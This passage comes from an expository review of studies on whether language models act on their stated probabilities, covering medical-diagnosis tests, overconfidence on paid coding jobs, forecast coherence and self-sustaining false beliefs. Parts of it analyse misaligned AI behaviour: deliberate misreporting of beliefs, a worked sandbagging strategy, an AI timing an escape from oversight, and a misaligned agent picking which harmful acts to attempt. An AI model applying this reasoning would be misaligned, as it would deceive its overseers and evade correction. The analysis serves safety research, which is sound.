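An agent that passes both tests could still be badly wrong. Suppose it starts reporting the square of each probability, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.3 becomes 0.09. It still passes, because patients who had the same probability still do, and the order of the probabilities is unchanged. Yet 30 percent of the patients to whom it now assigns a 9 percent chance of illness may be ill. The tests give the same result whether the agent believes the lower figures or reports them to make the risk look small. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could pass while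 deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

Wilder thinks the results justify saying that language models have beliefs, at least in simple tasks with one unknown fact and a short list of actions. He thinks harder tasks are needed to test this description further. He also asks what holds the belief, since the same model may answer differently under other instructions or after a longer conversation. If a probability from one conversation contradicts a diagnosis from another, the model may therefore be inconsistent, or the two conversations may have put it in different states that are each consistent.

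### Estimating how closely choices follow expected utility

Helzner uses only an agent's choices and doesn't ask it for probabilities. In his model, the parameter α measures how sensitive the agent's choices are to expected utility. The chance of choosing an option with expected utility V is proportional to e^(αV), on a scale where the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. If two options have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, an agent chooses the better one 50 percent of the time when α = 0, 73 percent when α = 10, and 99 percent when α = 50.

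Helzner tested the method on 50 simulated agents whose true α he knew. His 90 percent intervals contained the true value for 45 of them, as expected. The estimates of beliefs and utilities were much less precise, and errors in one tended to accompany errors in the other, because it is hard to separate beliefs from utilities using choices alone.

Lotteries with stated probabilities solve this problem in principle, because they leave only the utilities unknown, but they hardly helped in practice. When Helzner replaced 25 of 50 ordinary choices with lotteries, the intervals for the utilities narrowed by only 0.8 percent. For α, the number of choices mattered more than their type. Going from 25 to 50 ordinary choices reduced the error by 27 percent.

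He then applied the method to two now-obsolete models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose which insurance claims to send for investigation and which of several gambles to take, some with partly unknown odds. Helzner varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random as it rises. On the gambles, GPT-4o's estimated α fell from 110 at a temperature of 0 to 52 at 1.5, and it also fell on the insurance claims. Claude showed no clear trend in either task. But on the insurance claims, Helzner could reliably have detected only a fall of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, and GPT-4o's was about 25, so the result does not show that the two models respond differently to temperature.

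α describes how far an agent's actions respond to its beliefs and values together, which is close to the third factor that separated the agents in the command example. It does not measure accuracy, because an agent that is irrationally pessimistic about gambles with unknown odds can have a high α if the method attributes its choices to pessimistic beliefs. For the insurance claims, the belief part of the model had 64 free parameters and the choices supplied at most 29 independent comparisons, so even unlimited repetition of the same choices could not have recovered the beliefs. A low α is also ambiguous, because it may come from random choices or from an agent that consistently maximises something other than expected utility.

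### Working out what errors cost

Asking a model for a probability is one way around the trade-off between beliefs and utilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (May 2026) did this with the same four models and medical settings in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They treated each model's stated probability as its belief and worked out which utilities would best explain its diagnoses.

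If a model cannot defer and diagnoses a disease whenever it puts the probability above 0.2, it acts as if missing a case were four times as bad as a false alarm, since 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. This inference assumes that the model acts on the probability it reports. If it reports 0.2 but acts on an estimate of 0.4, it is treating a missed case as only 1.5 times as bad, since 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. The researchers added random noise to the reported probabilities and found that the inferred ratios barely changed, so small random errors are less of a concern. The inferred ratio would still be wrong for a model that always understates its estimates.

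The table shows how often a model's diagnosis matched the one implied by its probability and a set of costs. The first column uses the costs the model reported. The other columns use costs the researchers inferred from its choices.

| Model | Costs it reported | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, own probability supplied | Inferred costs, true probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
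| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

The models described their own priorities poorly. For the third column of figures, the researchers took the probability a model had stated in one conversation and included it in the request for a diagnosis. The match for GPT-5 with high reasoning then rose from about three-quarters to 100 percent. Including the number should have made little difference if the model had already been relying on it, so the rise suggests that some of the failures in the February study occurred because the models were not using the probabilities they stated.

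However, supplying a probability also made the models less willing to defer, so it may have changed their priorities as well as the belief they acted on. The match can also make a model look better than it is. In some settings, models deferred almost every time when they were not given a probability, and a low enough penalty for deferring explains that perfectly.

The last column bears most directly on accuracy, because these models received the true probability for each patient. If beliefs and priorities were separate, the researchers could have predicted the reduction in loss by replacing each model's probabilities with the true ones and keeping its inferred costs the same. But the correlation between the predicted and actual reductions was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when the researchers also updated the costs, but they estimated the new costs from the same decisions they were predicting, which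 makes a good fit easier. Evidently, the models did not just substitute the true probabilities and otherwise decide as before.

Telling the models how heavily to weigh each error worked better, though unevenly. The inferred weights usually moved in the requested direction, but some moved too little, some too far, and a minority in the wrong direction. Stating the weights also affected beliefs. When Yamin and colleagues included them in the request for a probability, the answers typically moved by 0.11 to 0.22, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 when they repeated the original question. For three of the four models, these probabilities also did worse on the independence test.

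### Training models to act on their own probabilities

In October, Yamin and colleagues tried to correct these faults through training, using the six small models and 20 datasets described earlier. One version of the training taught a model to keep its original probability and act on it in a brief answer, and another taught it to write out the calculation as well.

Brief answers improved for every model in every condition tested. Decisions contradicted the model's own probability about as often in subjects it had not trained on as in familiar ones. Models had more trouble with unfamiliar descriptions of the payoffs. For example, a model trained on insurance and support programs might have to recognize the same decision when it is presented as a bet. When the researchers left a whole type of description out of the training, 16 to 43 percent of decisions still contradicted the stated probability.

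Training the models to write out the calculation worked best on familiar descriptions, where three of the larger models misapplied the costs less than 2 percent of the time. But these models had little room to improve, since without training they erred only 5 to 8 percent of the time when asked to reason. On unfamiliar types of description, three of the six models did worse after this training than when they reasoned without it.

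Training also made beliefs more stable. With brief answers, stating the costs shifted beliefs by 0.16 to 0.24 before training and by 0.02 to 0.12 afterward. Here the subject mattered more than the wording, since the remaining shift was two to three times as large in unfamiliar subjects, while unfamiliar descriptions of the payoffs added at most 0.02. Keeping a belief fixed and acting on it therefore seem to be different skills, and a model can learn one without the other.

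In a further experiment, half of the problems lacked one or both costs and included irrelevant details, such as how long an intervention takes. For these problems, a model had to say which costs were missing and decline to decide. Before training, models giving brief answers identified the situation correctly in 11 to 43 percent of cases. Training raised this to 85 percent for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93 percent for the others. The trained models still misapplied the costs in 12 to 27 percent of the complete problems. Passing those problems to a second model, trained only to decide, gave an overall accuracy of 88 to 99 percent for five of the six models.

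Recognizing a missing cost is a matter of accuracy because there is a correct answer about what the problem contains, so the models became more accurate in that limited sense. But the training did not aim to make their probabilities about students, patients or customers more accurate, and the researchers did not report whether those probabilities were closer to actual outcomes after training.

Training could have moved the model's probabilities further from the actual outcomes. Suppose a model estimates a 20 percent dropout risk for a group of students, but raises its estimate to 60 percent when given the costs, and 60 percent of the group do drop out. Training would teach it to return to 20 percent. If unnecessary support and a missed dropout have equal costs, the model would then withhold support that it previously gave. Its decisions would be consistent with its original belief but worse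 than before. The same training would help if the original estimate was right and the costs had distorted it. Because the datasets include the actual outcomes, the researchers could check whether training more often helps or harms accuracy by scoring the probabilities against those outcomes before and after training.

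## Overconfident agents deciding which jobs to accept

The medical tests did not penalize models for stating wrong probabilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) made such errors costly by offering language models a series of paid programming jobs in a simulation. Before each job, a model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers report that every model's decisions fitted its stated chances well, but some models earned almost nothing.

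### Nine jobs in a row

Each job was a short Python task from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The model earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. It received nine offers in one conversation, so it could look back at its earlier decisions and results. If it declined a job, it never found out whether it would have succeeded.

Barkan and colleagues drew the jobs from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that none had. Each sequence had nine jobs, each either solvable or unsolvable, and every model went through all 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns once. Half of the jobs at each position were therefore solvable, whatever had come before. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the researchers had built the set, so the researchers replaced any task that no longer fitted its group when testing these two models.

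Suppose a model chooses jobs only to maximize its average profit and estimates its chance of success at 0.8 on every job. It expects to make 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60 per job, so it accepts all nine and expects $5.40 in total. But it succeeds on only half of them and earns nothing on average. A model with perfect foresight would accept only the solvable half and earn $0.50 per job offered, or $4.50 in total.

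Accepting fewer jobs is not enough to make money. The average profit per job offered is

0.5 × (share of solvable jobs accepted − share of unsolvable jobs accepted).

A model that declines jobs at random lowers both shares equally and still earns nothing. It has to be able to tell the two kinds of job apart, at least roughly. Consider a model that gives these chances to 100 jobs:

| Stated chance of success | Solvable jobs | Unsolvable jobs |
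|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 30 |

If the model accepts every job it rates above 0.5, it accepts them all and earns nothing. If it accepts only the jobs it rates at 0.9, it gains $35 and loses $20, a profit of $0.15 per job offered. Its estimates are equally inflated in both cases, but the second rule makes use of their order.

In a companion post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, the researchers did this calculation with GPT-4.1's estimates. Taking the estimates at face value meant accepting every job, which earned nothing. Applying the best possible cutoff to the same estimates would have earned about $0.10 per job.

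### Which models learned from failure

All the models were overconfident at the start and remained so. Even at the ninth job, their average stated chance of success was above 0.5.

Some models nevertheless learned to decline jobs. By the fifth job, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, and its profit rose, although it had become no better at telling solvable jobs from unsolvable ones. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and kept earning roughly nothing. Greater general ability did not guarantee better learning, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

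Barkan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to accepting fewer jobs, because the models' ability to tell jobs apart improved only slightly. Without that ability, though, accepting fewer jobs would have earned nothing.

The models' instructions told them that a failed job meant they had been overconfident and should be "more judicious in the future", so they may not have worked out on their own that they should be more careful. A model could follow this advice without changing its beliefs, which would explain why acceptance rates fell much further than stated chances of success did.

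### How strict the rationality test is

Barkan and colleagues conclude that all the models approximately maximized expected utility, given the chances of success they stated. The researchers grouped each model's decisions by how much money it had at the time, from −$8 to $8. For each amount, they found the cutoff that best separated the jobs the model accepted from those it declined. Nearly all decisions fell on the correct side of the cutoff.

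This shows that decisions and stated chances went together, but the test is lenient. The model gave both in one reply, with the chance first, so it could choose a decision to match the number it had just written. The researchers also picked each cutoff after seeing the decisions it had to fit. A model that accepted 95 percent of jobs at random would score at least 95 percent, because a cutoff of zero would fit all of its acceptances. Only two of the 512 sequences could take a model down to −$8 before its last job, so the cutoff there had to fit at most two decisions.

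They then used the cutoffs to calculate a utility function. If a model with w dollars has a cutoff of p, it should be indifferent to a job with exactly that chance of success. Its utility u must therefore satisfy

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

which we can rearrange as

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p)/p) × (u(w) − u(w − 1)).

The researchers checked that utility rises with money, as it should for a rational agent, but no model can fail this check. (1 − p)/p is positive for any cutoff p between 0 and 1, so if one dollar adds utility, the next must too. Even a model with a cutoff of 0.2 at even amounts of money and 0.9 at odd amounts would pass.

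The fitted utilities can also be hard to believe. Suppose a model's cutoff is always 0.8, and set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Each dollar then adds a quarter as much utility as the one before. Starting from 0, losing a dollar lowers utility by 4, and no gain raises it by more than 4/3. The agent would therefore refuse a bet with a 75 percent chance of winning a million dollars and a 25 percent chance of losing one dollar.

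A more natural explanation is that the model acts on a lower chance of success than the one it states. If it states 0.8 but acts as if its chance were 0.5, its cutoff will be a stated chance of 0.8 even if it has no aversion to risk. The belief it acts on would then be more accurate than the one it states. Barkan and colleagues recognize that the two could differ, and treat the close fit between decisions and stated chances as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. But this test, like the medical ones, would miss inflated chances that kept the jobs in the same order.

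Changing the stakes would make the test stricter. The utilities in this example imply that the model should accept a job that pays $2 if it succeeds and costs $2 if it fails only when the chance of success is above 94 percent. If the model accepted such jobs at 80 percent, the fitted utilities would be wrong. Asking for the chance and the decision in separate conversations, as in the medical tests, would also help.

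Other studies find a weaker link between self-knowledge and action. Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, tested 16 mostly older models on two-part tasks. When a part came from a subject where the model was weak, the model answered it wrongly 60 percent of the time. Telling models their own scores made no significant difference, but a system that decided for them whether to answer cut the figure to 14 percent. Part of that drop is automatic, because unanswered questions cannot count as failures. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized that it could not complete a task but submitted an answer anyway. This can be rational if a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank one.

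### Predictions before and during the work

Barkan and colleagues also asked the models to predict their success without any jobs or money involved. Every model overestimated how many of the 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks it would solve, though most were better than chance at predicting which ones. Newer and more capable Claude models were less overconfident and somewhat better at predicting which tasks they would solve, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. The researchers had to turn off reasoning, both here and in the job experiment, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before estimating its probability of success.

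In a third experiment, which used 499 longer software repair tasks, some models were allowed to reason. Models could use their tools up to 70 times per task and estimated their chance of success after each use. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, then rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became much less overconfident. The reasoning models predicted their success no better than the others.

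### Whether newer models know themselves better

The models in these experiments are now old. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three later models on 100 difficult software tasks. One copy of a model did the work, and another estimated the chance that the first would succeed.

| Model | Estimate before the work | Estimate after seeing the result | Estimate after looking for bugs | Actual success |
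|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 73% | 61% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 77% | 62% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 61% | 47% | 27% |

Seeing the finished work did not help the models tell successes from failures, and may have made them slightly worse at it. Asking them to look for bugs first made them less overconfident. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates for good and bad work by about the same amount, so it corrected the average estimate but did not help identify the failures.

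Results from later in 2026 are mixed. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, compared with 22 to 41 points for two small models. In a preliminary study in *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had models rate programs they had just written. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its scores. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points.

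That reversal may reflect the tasks more than Opus 5's self-knowledge. Opus 5 scored 96.8 percent, so it had little room to overrate itself, and on one program where it did badly it still guessed about 70 percent. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern more generally, with models most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. A model can therefore look better calibrated just because the test has become easy for it. This also matters for the job experiment, where half of the jobs were too hard for every model.

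Models look better in tests based on behavior. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* examines whether models use their own confidence well, without asking them to report it. It finds increasingly strong evidence of this ability in leading models released since early 2024. But newer models are not always better at choosing which questions to decline. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers, leaving its net score about the same.

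Training can improve self-assessment. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) taught small models to choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. A model trained to imitate a stronger model's explanations chose to solve 82.4 percent of math problems, almost exactly the share it could solve. But only 79.0 percent of its choices were right, compared with 81.8 percent if it had attempted every problem. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct choices, raised the share of right choices to 87.8 percent without reducing the model's ability to solve problems. Poor self-assessment may therefore not last once developers train against it.

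### Whether overconfidence makes an agent safer

Barkan and colleagues argue that models' poor self-knowledge currently limits the risk from several kinds of misaligned behavior, though they warn that this self-knowledge could improve quickly. One such behavior is sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below one's ability on a test. Suppose a model wants to score 50 percent and believes it can answer 90 percent of the questions, but can really answer 60 percent. It tries on 50/90 of the questions, chosen at random, and scores only 33 percent. When *Do LLMs know what they’re capable of?* simulated this strategy using the models' own stated chances of success, every model fell so far below its target that the score would have looked suspicious. Overconfidence doesn't limit sandbagging on an easy test, because a model that can answer every question cannot overestimate its ability.

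Another risk is an AI that waits for a chance to escape human oversight and is shut down if the attempt fails. The post modeled this with programming tasks in place of real opportunities, and found that many models would do about twice as well as chance. But it gave each model the best possible cutoff for deciding when to act, which removes the effect of overconfidence. An agent that learned caution the way Claude 3.5 Sonnet did could move toward that cutoff without getting better at judging individual opportunities.

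Overconfidence can also lead an agent to attempt harmful acts that a calibrated agent would skip. Suppose a misaligned agent meets 100 opportunities to do harm, with a 95 percent chance of succeeding at 10 of them and a 20 percent chance at each of the other 90. It acts only when it believes its chance is above 80 percent. A calibrated agent attempts only the 10 likely to succeed, while an overconfident agent attempts all 100.

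| Agent | Attempts if nobody intervenes | Successes if nobody intervenes | Successes if the first failure stops the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10 | 9.5 | About 7.6 |
| Overconfident | 100 | 27.5 | About 0.4 |

If nobody notices the failures, the overconfident agent does almost three times as much harm as the calibrated one. If people catch the first failure and stop the agent, the calibrated agent does about twenty times as much harm as the overconfident one. The second result assumes that people treat a clumsy failed attempt as a warning rather than an ordinary malfunction. It also assumes that failed attempts do no damage, which is false for an agent that wipes a database while trying to copy it.

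Training an agent to know its limits therefore makes it more useful if its intentions are good, because it hands over the jobs it would have got wrong. The drawback is that an agent with bad intentions also makes fewer of the mistakes that would have exposed it.

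## Whether consistent forecasters are accurate forecasters

Tests can reveal a programmer's overconfidence within minutes, but a forecast about 2028 can't be graded until 2028. We can, however, check now whether a forecaster's probabilities contradict one another. If forecasters who pass this check also tend to be right, the check could substitute for grading. Forecasting researchers usually call the absence of such contradictions consistency, but it is belief coherence, because it concerns probabilities rather than choices.

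### Why incoherent probabilities cost accuracy

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if a forecaster's probabilities break the laws of probability, some other set that obeys them scores better however things turn out. The philosopher James Joyce later developed this theorem into an argument for coherent beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains that such arguments apply rules such as dominance to beliefs, using a measure like accuracy in place of practical value.

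Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. Count what happens as 1 and what doesn't as 0. The total squared error of the two forecasts is then 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not it rains. If the forecaster had given 0.5 to each, the total would have been 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 in either case.

A graph shows why this always works. If the two probabilities are plotted as a point, the possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both lie on the line where the probabilities sum to 1. Moving a point from off that line to the nearest point on it brings it closer to every point on the line, including both truths. If the probabilities sum to 1 + e, this move subtracts e/2 from each and lowers the score by exactly e²/2. Here e is 0.2, so the score falls by 0.02. Similar reasoning applies to any finite set of events and to many scores besides squared error.

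But among coherent forecasts, only those that give rain a probability between about 0.49 and 0.51 are sure to beat the original pair. Someone who gives 0.99 to rain and 0.01 to no rain is coherent, but scores about 1.96 if it stays dry, nearly four times as bad as the incoherent forecaster's score.

The guarantee also applies only to the total score. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster who gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1 percent and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5 percent. These forecasts are inconsistent because any win by at least 5 percent is also a win by at least 1 percent. The nearest coherent pair is 0.45 and 0.45, which has a better total score whatever happens. But if the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the original 0.40 was correct, and changing it to 0.45 makes that forecast worse.

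### Checking forecasts against each other

The theorem does not show whether coherent forecasters are more accurate in practice. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested this using 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All the questions were about events in 2024 that happened after the tested models' training data ended.

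They used GPT-4o to turn these into groups of related questions. From a single question, it wrote a negation and a paraphrase. From two questions A and B, it wrote "A and B", "A or B" and "B if A". To avoid odd combinations, such as SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest, they had a model rate the relevance of 2,000 combinations and kept the 200 most relevant for each check. They also rejected questions that were not related in the intended way. The forecasters then answered each question separately.

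Paleka and colleagues priced each violation as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. They treated its probabilities as opening prices in a market that rewards traders for moving prices toward the truth. If the forecaster gives x to an event and y to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y)).

This is zero when x and y sum to 1. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. For 0.89 and 0.01 it is about 0.057, although both sums are off from 1 by 0.1. The first forecast in the latter pair implies an 11 percent chance that the event won't happen and the second a 1 percent chance, which is a large disagreement for a bettor.

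The table gives the correlation between each forecaster's violations and its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| A × (B if A) = (A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" is within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| A and its negation sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
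| "A or B" is within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A forecaster can pass some checks without knowing anything. One that answers 50 percent to every question never violates the negation check. But it fails the check in the first row, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may be one reason that check is more informative.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that general ability could explain much of the correlation between coherence and accuracy. They compared the models' forecasting accuracy with their error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and found correlations of 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. Coherence across all ten checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than this exam, which doesn't test forecasting.

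### Results for newer models

Later models do well on the simplest checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two of them. One tests whether a model gives bitcoin a lower chance of passing $220,000 than of passing $200,000.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 models' forecasts of stock returns by asking 14 overlapping questions about each stock's return the next day. A bettor could exploit inconsistencies in the forecasts to guarantee a profit, which ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' rankings by coherence and by accuracy were similar, with a correlation of 0.91. However, their Brier scores, which measure accuracy, differed by only about 10 percent (0.197 to 0.216), while the guaranteed profit differed by a factor of 100. Some models may also have seen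 the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) used questions with a known correct probability. Some were about whether a claim was true, given reports from a source and the source's track record. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that the source is careful, and a probability that the claim is true of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The model should then give the claim a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If it gives 0.6 when asked directly, at least one of its numbers must be wrong.

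The table compares this gap between a model's answers with the error in its direct answer. Both are in log-odds, where a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50 percent.

| Model | Gap between its own answers | Error in its direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
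| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

GLM and Gemini were equally incoherent, but Gemini's errors were much larger. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, the most coherent model, made errors about four times as large as the gap between its answers.

Within each model, questions with larger gaps had larger errors, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, since two answers far apart cannot both be close to the truth. But when the gap was 0.1 or less, the direct answers were still off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, depending on the model. A large gap is therefore good evidence of an error, and much stronger evidence than a small gap is of accuracy.

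### Forcing forecasts to be coherent

If incoherence caused most of the inaccuracy, removing it should make forecasts much more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by adjusting GPT-4o mini's forecasts to pass a particular coherence check. The adjusted forecasts were more coherent on that check, but they were not reliably more accurate, nor more coherent on other checks.

Yuan and colleagues compared several repairs on GPT-5.1, which could search the web for news published before each question. They created related questions for each of 1,587 test questions and scored accuracy only on the originals.

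| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "the probabilities must sum to 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a small model to reconcile the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |

The two repairs that made the forecasts perfectly coherent helped accuracy least, and one of them reduced it. This is compatible with the theorem. A language model asked to reconcile the forecasts may produce a coherent set that is not guaranteed to score better. Moving to the nearest coherent set does guarantee a better total score, but some of the improvement may be on the added questions, which the researchers did not count.

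The trained model did best, and it had two advantages besides coherence. Its training rewarded accuracy on past questions, and it could read GPT-5.1's reasoning for every forecast in the group. Without that reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7 percent. Two conflicting forecasts may rest on different evidence, such as polls and the state of the economy. A forecaster who considers both kinds of evidence can do better than one who only averages the forecasts.

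### Economists and prostate cancer

A survey of people found no link between consistency and accuracy. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, asked 133 men at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association, nearly all of them economists, about the PSA test, a blood test that screens for prostate cancer.

The interviewer told each man that 5 percent of a group test positive and 2.5 percent have cancer, then asked for the chance of cancer given a positive test and the chance of a positive test given cancer. By Bayes' rule, the first must be half the second, since 2.5 is half of 5. The published figures, 34 and 68 percent, fit this rule, but so would 5 and 10 percent. Berg and colleagues measured accuracy with separate questions about an American man's lifetime chance of being diagnosed with prostate cancer, which was 17.7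 percent, and of dying from it, which was 2.8 percent.

The correlation between incoherence and inaccuracy was −0.04. The 24 men whose answers fitted Bayes' rule perfectly were typically off by a factor of about 3.5 on the accuracy questions, compared with about 2.5 for the others. That difference could be due to chance. The sample was large enough to detect a moderate correlation but could easily have missed a weak one.

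Several differences could explain why coherence and accuracy were linked in language models but not in the economists. The models varied widely in general ability, which affects both arithmetic and knowledge, while the economists had similar training. In the survey, Berg and colleagues tested coherence with a single ratio and accuracy with different facts so that neither measure would depend on the other. In the studies of language models, the same forecast usually counts toward both measures, so one bad number can worsen both scores.

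Whether coherence indicates accuracy also depends on the kind of error. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.3. One forecaster is right on average, but each of its answers is randomly 0.1 too high or too low, so its probabilities for rain and no rain often don't sum to 1. Another always gives 0.5 for each. The second is coherent, but it adds 0.04 to the expected squared error of each forecast, compared with 0.01 for the first. Coherence checks can detect random errors like the first forecaster's, and averaging reduces them, which fits the improvement Yuan and colleagues got from averaging. The checks are much less useful against ignorance, because an economist who has never looked up the death rate from prostate cancer cannot work it out from Bayes' rule.

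The survey also asked whether the men had taken the test. Neither their beliefs about the risks nor the coherence of those beliefs did much to predict who had. Men who reported being influenced by a doctor were about 27 percentage points more likely to have taken it, after adjusting for their beliefs and other factors. Making the men's beliefs more coherent or more accurate might have had little effect on whether they took the test.

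### Whether next-word predictors must be incoherent

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models cannot be fully coherent because of how they produce answers. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, then outputs the likeliest word or draws one at random. When we ask it for a forecast, it does the same with numbers. Suppose A and B cannot both happen, and the model divides its probability among three views:

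| View | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

If the model always gives the likeliest answer, it assigns 30 percent to A, 40 percent to B and 30 percent to "A or B", because two of the views include the last figure. A bettor can sell it a $100 ticket on A for $30 and one on B for $40, then buy one on "A or B" from it for $30. The model loses $40 whatever happens. Goldstein shows that the same mechanism can produce circular preferences, and suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from a rogue AI.

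This mechanism would also reduce accuracy. If the weighted averages are the true chances, giving the most likely answers instead raises the expected squared error over the three questions from about 0.602 to 0.658, or 9 percent. But if the model draws its answers at random, we can still recover the accurate forecast by asking each question many times and averaging the answers, which gives 21, 25 and 46 percent in the long run.

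Goldstein acknowledges that his conclusion assumes that the model's word probabilities reflect a coherent set of views and that the model is uncertain about which number to state. He defends the second assumption by pointing out that training to predict text discourages certainty. However, a model that reasons in writing could average the views first and then be nearly certain of the answer, 21 percent. Training that rewards accurate forecasts would encourage this. In Potash's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from those implied by its other answers by only 1.5 percentage points on average, even though it answered every question in a separate conversation. So even if some incoherence is unavoidable, it can be small.

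Goldstein also accepts that a model can stay coherent within one conversation, where it can see its earlier answers. This coherence may not make it more accurate. If the model in the example has given 30 percent for A and 40 percent for B, it must give 70 percent for "A or B" to stay coherent. The true chance is 46 percent, so 70 percent is further off than the 30 percent it would have given in a separate conversation.

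## Optimal choice on a false model of the world

An agent's actions affect what it observes. The models in the job experiment, for example, never found out whether they would have succeeded at the jobs they declined. An agent can therefore keep making the best choice given a false belief and never see the evidence against it. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this explains three common faults of language models: sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and deception.

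### How a false belief sustains itself

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), by the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo, introduced the framework. A true process determines the probability of every result of every action. The agent does not know this process but has a set of models of it. The set is misspecified if it does not contain the true model.

The agent favors whichever model best fits the results of its own actions. If an event has a true probability of p and a model gives it q, the misfit is

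p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. The agent adds up the misfit over its actions, weighted by how often it takes each one. An action it never takes has a weight of zero, so a model can be completely wrong about that action and still fit perfectly.

The agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility under the best-fitting model. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the results of that action make the same model fit best again, so the agent has no reason to change its belief or behavior, and its choices remain fully consistent.

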